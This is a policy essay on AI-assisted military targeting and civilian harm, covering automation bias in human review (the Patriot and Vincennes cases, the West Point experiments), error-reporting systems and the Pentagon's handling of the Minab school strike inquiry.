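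| Civilian deaths and injuries, from military and outside sources | To measure the result |

If Maven marks a shepherd and the crew holds fire, as in the fourth row, Airwars has no strike to count. The Somalia data therefore leave out the software's best results.

A Pentagon instruction from December 2023 already requires commands to collect and archive accurate data on operations as far as practicable, and one stated purpose of its harm assessments is to identify and document causes. The annual casualty report lists the date, place and type of operation for each incident. Adding a column for software would be a small change to the report, but somebody would have to retrieve the information from the targeting system.

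The comparison should cover strikes under the same rules. In Somalia, researchers could compare April to November 2017, when the looser rules applied but Maven had not arrived, with the two years that followed. However, those eight months probably contain only a few dozen strikes. To reliably detect a fall from 1 in 5 strikes that harm civilians to 1 in 7, researchers would need nearly 700 strikes in each group. Detecting a fall to 1 in 10 would still take about 200 in each. The people who count the casualties should also not know which strikes used AI, so that their expectations don't affect the count.

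The war with Iran had more than enough strikes for this comparison, but Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes there, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus. That leaves very few strikes without Maven to compare them with. Withholding the whole system from some units in wartime would be hard to justify if commanders believe it saves lives. But new features rarely reach every unit on the same day. The Pentagon could choose at random which units receive a feature first, such as the warnings about civilian buildings, and compare their results with those of the units still waiting. No unit would lose a tool it already had.

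Replaying old strikes would be quicker. The military has released more than 1,000 of its civilian harm assessments, and Airwars researchers have been coding declassified ones with several universities. If the military still has the drone video, it could run today's software on the minutes before each strike and count how often the software would have marked the civilians. It would also need to include strikes that harmed no civilians, because software that always raised a warning would catch every civilian, but crews would soon ignore it. The replay would show whether the crew would have received a warning, but not how they would have responded.

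Secrecy makes it hard to test whether AI has reduced harm to civilians. In 2025, Africa Command stopped sharing its assessments of civilian harm, according to a news report archived by Airwars. When a journalist asked Southern Command whether AI had helped with its strikes on boats, a spokesperson declined to answer, citing operational security (theiceman, *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*). But a test would not have to reveal how any particular strike came about. An inspector general with access to the records could publish the number of strikes with and without AI, and the number of civilians killed in each group. Congress could ask for this, and *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions it could put to defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

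## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Armed forces that use AI in targeting usually promise that a person will approve every strike. The protection this gives depends on how often that person notices a wrong recommendation. In a 2025 experiment, West Point cadets accepted about 8% of an AI's wrong answers, compared with about 18% for civilians of similar age and education. But the cadets had only ten aircraft to identify, and they gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 faced much harder conditions, with about a minute to decide and little to check the machine against.

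### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong alert, which is an error of commission, or fail to act because no alert came, which is an error of omission. An analyst makes the first kind of error by approving a strike on a water truck because software labelled it a rocket launcher, and the second by overlooking a real launcher that the software left unmarked. Press reports suggest that staff at US Central Command skipped a check on the Minab school because they expected Maven to flag old intelligence. If so, that was also an error of omission.

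Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a machine's output although it is more reliable than the alternative. More than half of the detections by Maven's first algorithms were wrong, so the special operators in Somalia who disconnected the algorithms were probably being sensible rather than showing algorithm aversion. Similarly, someone who follows wrong advice isn't necessarily biased. If a detector is right 95% of the time and the user has no better information, following it is reasonable.

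People can trust a machine too much even when they have plenty of time. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the British Post Office, which relied on an accounting system despite substantial evidence that it was faulty. As a result, 736 people who ran local branches were wrongfully prosecuted.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. In one mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in another it fires unless an operator stops it.

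In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. When no answer came, they fired, killing both airmen on the Tornado.

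The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists training among several causes. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

But the crew had few ways to catch the mistake. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no wider picture of the airspace. They lacked the codes for one of the identification signals that coalition aircraft used, and the Tornado's other signal had failed without its aircrew knowing. The computer's criteria also covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed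 the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew trusted the machine too much, mainly because the Army had taught them to.

About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how this happened despite a new safeguard. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before anyone fired, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. But in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and with no missile there,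 the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, and so gave the order that led to the launch without deciding to launch anything.

Hawley traces the Army's trust in the Patriot to the 1991 Gulf War, when crews first used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. After the war, the Army was proud of the system and grew complacent, despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

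### What the crew of the Vincennes got wrong

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing.

Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. The official record does not support the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He wrote that the sensor data was accurate,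 but that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew therefore had no machine identification to reject, but they did get the altitude wrong when Aegis had it right.

The F-14 label came from an operator who had picked up a military identification signal, probably from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. He had aimed his query at the airport and did not move it to follow the airliner.

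The reason the crew reported a descent is less clear. A Navy medical team attributed the report to stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously reject data that doesn't fit. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history, gives another explanation. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old number to a US Navy jet that was descending towards a carrier. When the captain asked about the old number, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. If so, the crew trusted the computer's answer too readily, which is closer to automation bias than to aversion.

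In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argues that such accidents result more from how armed forces buy and design software than from the crews. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out by comparing altitudes taken at different times, in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator in the 1970s. The Navy discussed the software specification with RCA at a single meeting of a few hours.

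Ding finds the same pattern in the Patriot, whose problems with telling friend from foe had appeared in exercises years before the war. After 2003, an Army project meant to study the operators' vigilance ended up emphasizing design faults. Official inquiries seldom look that far back. The 153-page Vincennes report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

This is only partly convincing, because the crew of the Vincennes could still have caught the altitude error. The display in front of the captain's air defence adviser showed the altitude increasing, but he passed on the report of a descent without looking.

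Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita contrast the Army, which preferred to run the Patriot automatically, with the Navy, which had several sailors identify each aircraft even when Aegis could do it. Both approaches ended in disaster at least once. A few accidents under such different conditions can't show which approach is safer.

### Testing 9,000 members of the public

Accidents show that people can miss a machine's mistakes, but not how often. To measure this, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants compared an aircraft's features, such as the shape of its wings and tail, with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's.

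Each participant completed five practice rounds with feedback, then identified ten aircraft from partly hidden pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

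How often people switched after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. Those with the least knowledge and experience switched 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with some background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge makes them careful.

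The results fit this explanation but do not establish it. About half of the advice was correct, so many of the switches were improvements. Few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. A better sign that knowledge helps comes from participants who had done badly in practice. When they switched between a right and a wrong answer, those with little AI background ended up with the right one about half the time, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those with a lot.

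### Cadets against civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used only the AI advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture.

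| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, only when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row, which is the most useful, shows that cadets would accept about eight of every 100 wrong answers from the AI, and civilians about 18. The 95% confidence intervals are 4% to 12% for cadets and 15% to 21% for civilians. Cadets also showed good calibration, changing their answers almost twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

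The cadets may have been better at recognising aircraft. With only two possible answers, the civilians' 52% in practice is about what they would have scored by guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, even from a machine of unknown quality. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for the practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

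The counting method probably explains why both groups in the last row appear to have rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, we would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the study counted 516. It therefore seems to include every such round, even those in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. If the AI was right in half of them, the study counted cadets as rejecting correct advice 229 times out of about 258. People who recognised 77% of the practice aircraft are unlikely to have turned down good advice that often. Most had presumably already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

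The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it can't show what happens in the tenth hour of a shift or with hundreds of targets waiting. The cadets were students with no experience as targeters, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. It tested only errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

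Experience might not help serving analysts catch errors as much as expected. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and recommend repeating it with sergeants and mid-career officers. In earlier surveys, US military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how it should be used. Those surveys measured attitudes, which may not predict what an officer does when a target appears.

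### When the machine is usually right

People tend to check a machine less when it rarely fails. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is probably both because the few remaining errors may be the hardest to recognise and because someone who has checked 200 correct recommendations in a row has learned that checking is a waste of time. An Army general described a Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

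Better software can still reduce the number of errors that get through. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, then a reviewer who sees *N* recommendations accepts *Ne*(1 − *c*) wrong ones. The figures below are invented:

| Software | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share caught | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
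| Early version, careful reviewer | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Better version, reviewer slightly less careful | 40 | 60% | 16 |
| Better version, reviewer much less careful | 40 | 40% | 24 |
| Excellent version, reviewer approves everything | 10 | 0% | 10 |

In the third row, better software leads to more accepted errors. In the last row, the reviewer has become useless, but fewer errors get through than with the early version and a careful reviewer, so a commander could reasonably prefer the excellent software.

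That preference holds only while the software stays excellent. If the force moves to a new landscape and the error rate returns to 100 per 1,000, a reviewer who approves everything will accept all 100 errors, five times as many as the careful reviewer accepted from the early version. Detectors have lost this much accuracy when moved to new places. Careful review is most needed just after such a change, but reviewers are least likely to check carefully then because the software has been reliable for so long.

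### A second look at the same data

A reviewer who checks a target against the same database the software used can't catch an error in that database, such as the stale record at Minab. The check confirms only that the software copied the record correctly, but it still adds a second signature to the target.

A reviewer who uses some of the same data as the software can still catch its mistakes by interpreting that data independently instead of relying on the software's label. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which software flags an unarmed person as a threat. A reviewer watches the same video, sees no weapon and goes no further. This check would not help if the video were old or showed the wrong street.

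People can also copy each other's errors. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had concluded this independently. The air defence officer said he had no reason to doubt colleagues who had been reliable before. By the time the report reached the captain, it seemed well confirmed, although it may have come from a single mistake. In their reviews of the investigation, Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have settled the captain's decision, while General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal.

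The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He saw on his own radar that it was climbing. He then aimed his missile radar at it, which would probably have made a fighter react, but the aircraft did not. He kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its far more advanced radar, had better information.

A second AI model can serve as a check if it uses different sensors and training data from the first. If the models share these, they may well fail on the same images. An article in Small Wars Journal notes that the Patriot's error with the Tornado was confined to one battery, and warns that an error in a widely used AI model would recur wherever that model runs.

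### What might help

Training has the most evidence behind it, though none of it is conclusive. Cadets, who learn about AI in their course, did better than civilians, but Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the teaching was the reason. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews how to question the computer's classification. Yet courses did not get much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He gives no error rates, so it is unclear whether the new training made such errors less common. He recommends more hands-on practice with difficult cases and fewer rote drills.

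In 2003, after the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force took the more drastic step of barring Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The crews fired no more missiles in that war. The rule involved people with a wider view of the airspace, but their permission could easily have come too late if Iraq had launched more ballistic missiles.

Better displays are an easier remedy. Crowe recommended looking at ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and Ding suggests an alert whenever the computer changes a track number. Either might have saved Flight 655. Adding explanations to an AI's output is less certain to help. Kahn and colleagues summarise the research, including Romeo and Conti's 2025 review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. They report that the most effective designs get users to verify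 the output themselves, and that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust.

Another option is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Both survey experiments did this with every participant, so they can't show whether it helps. Their error rates may also be too low for targeting, where analysts often see the software's marks first. An experiment could test this by showing the advice first to half of the participants, chosen at random. Judging every target twice would take up much of the time that the software saves, but analysts could do it for one image in 20. If the software had left some of these images unmarked, the exercise would also reveal errors of omission.

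Supervisors could also plant known errors among the real recommendations. A reviewer who checks 100 targets in a shift, 1% of them wrong, sees about one error. Planting five more raises that to about six and lets the supervisor measure what share of the planted errors the reviewer catches. The 2016 finding that people were more alert when the automation's accuracy varied is indirect evidence that this would help. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, or reviewers would learn to spot them. If a reviewer approved a planted error, the software would have to reliably remove it before it reached a crew able to fire.

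## When the system is wrong, who finds out?

An analyst who notices that a supposed rocket launcher is a water truck has prevented one bad strike. The software will probably make the same mistake again, so other analysts benefit only if they or the developers hear about it. US civil aviation has had a system for spreading such warnings since 1976, and the US Air Force has long had one for its own crashes. The US military does not seem to have anything comparable for errors by AI. After the strike on the school in Minab, the military established within a week that it was responsible, but almost nine months later it still had not published what went wrong.

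### From a mistake to a remedy

Before an organisation can learn from an error, someone has to notice it, record it and pass the record to people who can investigate. The investigators have to find the cause and get somebody to act on it. Then everyone else who runs the same risk needs to hear about it.

Information about an error can get lost at each of these six steps. If each step works 90% of the time, the lessons from about half of all errors (0.9⁶ = 53%) reach everyone who needs them. At 80% per step, the share falls to about a quarter. If people notice only one error in five and the other five steps each work 90% of the time, the share is 12%, and a better reporting form would hardly raise it.

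In 2019, an analyst saw that the Minab site had changed and completed the first two steps, but the note stayed in a tool with no link to the target database. Similarly, F-35 crews who kept critical data in their own spreadsheets knew that the official software was unreliable, but the official availability figures barely reflected the problem.

### How aviation does it

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

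The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. James Reason drew his advice on reporting from this scheme and one other.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what happened. If the reporter broke a rule unintentionally and the report arrives within ten days, the FAA generally imposes no penalty, even if it learns of the violation in some other way. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA's analysts, many of them experienced pilots and controllers, may call the reporter to ask questions. They then remove the names, warn the FAA or the industry about urgent hazards, and add reports to a public database.

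The scheme works largely because a pilot has something to gain from reporting and little to lose. NASA cannot punish anyone. It also cannot order an airline to change anything, so its warnings have an effect only if other people act on them.

Accidents need a different arrangement because somebody may deserve punishment. After a serious crash, the US Air Force holds a safety investigation to prevent another one. The investigators can promise witnesses that the Air Force will not use their statements to discipline them. They share the lessons within the military. A separate accident board gathers evidence for legal purposes and publishes a report. A pilot who speaks frankly to the safety investigators can still be punished, but only on the basis of other evidence.

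### Why war is harder

A pilot who descends too early shares the danger and usually learns of the mistake. Someone who approves a strike from another country may never learn that the people in the building were civilians. The people who know this were often killed in the strike, or live under a government at war with the one that carried it out.

Survivors in Minab could hardly have reported the error to the US military. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept out most foreign journalists. Families feared punishment for speaking to outsiders, while the government used the dead children in its propaganda. Airwars needed months to identify the victims.

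Legal liability is another obstacle to honest reporting. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The mission held that the failure to update the target database "went beyond mere negligence". The US State Department did not consider the mission's report credible. An officer who reports what he overlooked may be creating evidence against himself, and protection modelled on NASA's would not help because NASA's excludes crimes.

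Secrecy limits how widely the military can share warnings about a system's failures. A public warning that snow confuses a detector would help an enemy as much as an analyst. The military could instead send the warning to users of the Maven Smart System through its secure networks, accepting some risk of a leak.

These obstacles are all less serious for near misses. When an analyst rejects the label on the water truck, the analyst is a witness inside the organisation, there is no victim and usually no crime. Armed forces could therefore protect near-miss reports much as NASA does, even if they never find a good way to protect reports of unlawful strikes.

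### What happened to the Minab findings

US forces assess the results of a strike in up to three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target and damaged it. Cohen, of CNN, reported in July that analysts had finished both for Minab within a week. In the third stage, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. The military almost always does this straight after a noteworthy strike, according to CNN's three sources, but nobody had ordered it for Minab by early July.

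The early stages are not well suited to catching this kind of error. If an officer aims at the wrong building and the missile hits it, a damage assessment can record a success. At Minab, reports from Iran gave the military a reason to check, and verifying the claim that a school had been hit took some time.

The Pentagon announced a separate investigation in March and gave it to a general from outside US Central Command. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Central Command then "locked down" what the investigators had learned, according to CNN's sources, so only a handful of officers could read it. Commanders still launching strikes could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes.

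A US official defended this course to CNN, saying that the investigation was meant to supersede the third stage and that the two could not run together. The first two stages had already shown that the case needed a thorough inquiry by someone unconnected with Central Command or any agency that might have had a role in the strike. The official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers.

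The concern about independence is valid, because the DIA oversaw the outdated database and its analysts would have been reviewing their own agency's error. That is a reason to keep them from deciding who was at fault, but according to one of CNN's sources, the third stage would not have decided that. The source thought both reviews could have gone ahead together. The Air Force's separate inquiries into crashes support this view. They also show that an organization can keep interviews confidential and still learn from them, as long as someone extracts the lessons and passes them on.

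The investigator's independence also did not extend to the release of the report:

| Date in 2026 | State of the inquiry |
|---|---|
| First week of March | Analysts have completed two stages of damage assessment |
| March | Pentagon announces an independent investigation |
| April | Investigator submits findings to Central Command |
| 19 May | Central Command's chief says the investigation is "coming to an end" |
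| June | Central Command has finished, according to a person familiar with the inquiry |
| Early July | Nobody has ordered the third stage |
| Mid-October | Hegseth's advisers have reportedly ruled out a release before the elections of 3 November |
| 26 November | Findings still unpublished |

The May statement comes from Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), and the June one from an NBC News report, *Pentagon investigation into Iran school strike being finalized*, which also raised the possibility that the Pentagon would classify the result. The claim about the elections has weaker support because it comes from Crust News, a small outlet openly critical of the administration, which was summarising a Bloomberg report about what advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff. The elections cannot be the whole explanation,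 since O'Connor found the report still unreleased more than three weeks after them.

The Pentagon moved faster after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, taking responsibility and explaining much of what had happened in under a month. But it first defended the strike and changed its account only after reporters visited the site and questioned the evidence. Reporters could not do this freely in Minab. The failures behind the Kabul strike were also easier to investigate because they took place over hours rather than years.

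After Minab, Palantir changed the Maven Smart System, and the military tightened its procedures for updating planned targets. This suggests that people who knew the findings, or at least the outline of what went wrong, acted on them. Outsiders can't tell whether these were the right changes because they don't know which causes the investigator found. Neither can allied forces that use Maven, unless Washington has told them privately.

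### The dismissal of the DIA's director

On 22 June 2025, US aircraft struck three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. A leaked early DIA assessment put the setback at a few months. Trump insisted the programme was gone "for years" and called for CNN to fire one of its reporters, according to Defense One. Hegseth cited CIA, Israeli and international reports of severe damage, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, left the judgement to the intelligence community, Just Security reported. That August, Hegseth dismissed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse.

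CNN's sources connect this episode with Minab. They said the 2025 assessment came from a third-stage review, which the DIA began without an express request because it saw such reviews as its usual job. In 2026 the DIA did not begin one on the school. According to one source, senior leaders at the Pentagon and Central Command wanted to avoid a repeat of the year before.

The connection is plausible but unproven. The DIA may have held back in 2026 because somebody told it that the independent investigation had priority. Hegseth's reasons for the dismissal are also uncertain. A minister may have grounds to replace an agency head whose secret assessments leak or whose analysis is poor, and other agencies did assess the strikes more favourably. But two months was very early to conclude that the DIA had been wrong.

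Other officers saw an unwelcome finding followed by anger at the top and then a dismissal, which could make them less candid even if Hegseth had other reasons for the dismissal. An analyst who wants to avoid trouble can soften a conclusion, wait for a formal order or share the result with only a few people. These responses leave little evidence, so the deterrent effect would be hard to measure even if it were strong.

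Trump's statements made a frank report on Minab more awkward, because whoever publishes it may have to contradict him. In the summer he said he didn't think the United States had carried out the strike, and told Fox News that he doubted there could be "a conclusive report".

CNN's sources also said that Central Command and the Pentagon increasingly used classification powers meant for highly sensitive information to restrict basic planning details that the services used to share. An officer who isn't allowed to know about another unit's near miss can't compare it with his own.

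### Denied deaths in Somalia

Unwelcome reports were a problem well before 2025. In February 2020, US Africa Command had still acknowledged only the two deaths near El Buur. Airwars estimated at the time that US forces had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*. The estimate was based on 31 incidents that the command had confirmed or that at least two credible sources supported.

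Between 2016 and 2019, the command assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya. It never opened the kind of formal investigation that the Army often uses for such cases, and it interviewed no civilian witnesses. A spokesman said that staff could not reach places held by the armed group al-Shabab and could assess claims by other means. Lack of access is a reasonable explanation for not visiting sites, but witnesses can often talk by telephone, and Airwars collected names and photographs without visiting the sites.

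Africa Command was an extreme case of a common practice. Researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School reviewed 228 US military investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators inspected the site in 16% of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5%.

The definition of a legitimate target can keep an error from being noticed. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who headed US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that the military considered all men of fighting age legitimate targets if they were with suspected al-Shabab members in places it classed as supportive of the group. If a strike kills a farmer who fits this description, the military counts him as a legitimate target, so nobody has a reason to report an error.

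Outside pressure made a difference in Iraq and Syria, where the US-led coalition had admitted more than 1,300 civilian deaths, many after submissions from Airwars. That was about one death for every 27 of its roughly 35,000 strikes, while Africa Command admitted one for every 102 declared attacks. Much of the gap may come from the heavy bombing of cities such as Mosul and Raqqa, where any strike was more likely to kill civilians. But the coalition also had staff who took outside evidence seriously enough to change its count.

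Africa Command improved somewhat after 2020. It began to publish quarterly assessments, though it stopped sharing them in 2025. It also accepted that a February 2020 strike near Jilib had killed a civilian, after first saying that the strike had killed only a "terrorist". Airwars had used local reports to identify the victim as Nurto Kusow, a 17-year-old girl.

### Fewer people to find errors

An organisation can also find errors by paying people to look for them. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, checks whether weapons and software work under realistic conditions, and it does not answer to the services that buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 staff, about half its former size, and to stop using contractors. He argued that the office duplicated testing done elsewhere and that the cuts would save about $300 million a year.

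Some duplication probably existed, but a service that has promoted a system for years has an interest in a good result. A second test by an office without that interest is useful partly because it repeats the first. Year after year, the same office had recommended recording F-35 resets automatically when pilots did not report them.

Hegseth also cut the staff who deal with civilian harm by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. There may have been more than one round of cuts, since NPR (2026) dated major cuts to 2025, while Air Force Times, citing Politico, placed cuts to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and Central Command's casualty team in February 2026.

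The centre had been updating the no-strike lists, which include schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who led its work on harm assessments, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped this work and that people at the Pentagon knew the lists were out of date. He is a critic of the policy and lost a programme he had helped to build. Still, a team that updates a list of schools might find one that the targeting staff have missed, because it starts from civilian records instead of the target database.

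The Pentagon's inspector general can also find errors, but its evaluation of Maven is secret, so neither the public nor most of Maven's users can learn from it.

### Rules for reporting AI errors

Three parts of the US defence act for fiscal year 2026 touch on the problem. Section 1533 orders the defence secretary to assess all major AI systems with a standard framework, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* describes Section 1513, which calls for a security framework that includes incident reporting but focuses mainly on theft, tampering and the supply chain. A third provision, described in AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons.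 These rules may improve what senior officials know about a system, but none of them clearly gives the analyst with the water truck somewhere to send a report.

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a programme under which the Pentagon would report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities at every stage from development to use. The proposal is in the subcommittee's draft for the next defence act (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). No federal programme currently monitors AI incidents comprehensively, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

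Under the draft, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm or foreseeably could, operates outside its approved limits, or performs materially worse. The water truck would qualify, since a wrong label could foreseeably lead to a death. Minab is less clear. If the Maven Smart System accurately displayed an outdated record, it stayed within its limits and performed no worse than usual, and whether it caused harm is open to dispute. But the draft also covers vulnerabilities, including systemic issues that create safety risks. Software that presents a ten-year-old record without a warning fits that description well, and someone could have reported it before the war.

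The definition may also be too broad. If every false detection counts as an incident, a single search of a large area could generate 1,000 reports that nobody would read.

The draft provides for protected disclosures by soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. Wiley points out that contractors who report in good faith get limited protection, because the draft rules out only adverse contract action taken "on the basis of that report alone". A company might fear that officials would find a second reason. NASA's scheme offers firmer protection, with a fixed deadline and a penalty that the FAA waives. Wiley also warns that companies may hesitate to show the military unfinished models if every weakness must be reported, which would mean errors are found at a later, more dangerous stage.

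Another section of the House draft would update the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and extend it to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force. It would set requirements for testing, human involvement and auditability, so that investigators could reconstruct what a system did. Auditability would probably have helped most after the death in al-Qaim, because it is still unclear whether AI helped choose the target.

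### What Congress knows

Members of Congress have had trouble finding out even basic facts. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what role AI had played in selecting targets in Iran, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. In July, some two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings on the Minab school strike, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Kaine separately asked who still had to sign off on the report, and set a deadline of 14 August. Members of both parties have complained. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information.

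Other members of Congress made little effort to find out. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said he could not tell whether a person always approves strikes, and added, "I'm not looking for detail like that," according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

Congress applies pressure mainly through funding. The Senate's draft defence bill would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he hands over details of the strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026). This might produce one report, but it would not create a routine for handling the next error. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues that such a routine is missing, since no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to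 civilians. An automatic pause would have a military drawback that an automatic audit would not, because an enemy could exploit the pause or even fake an incident to trigger one.

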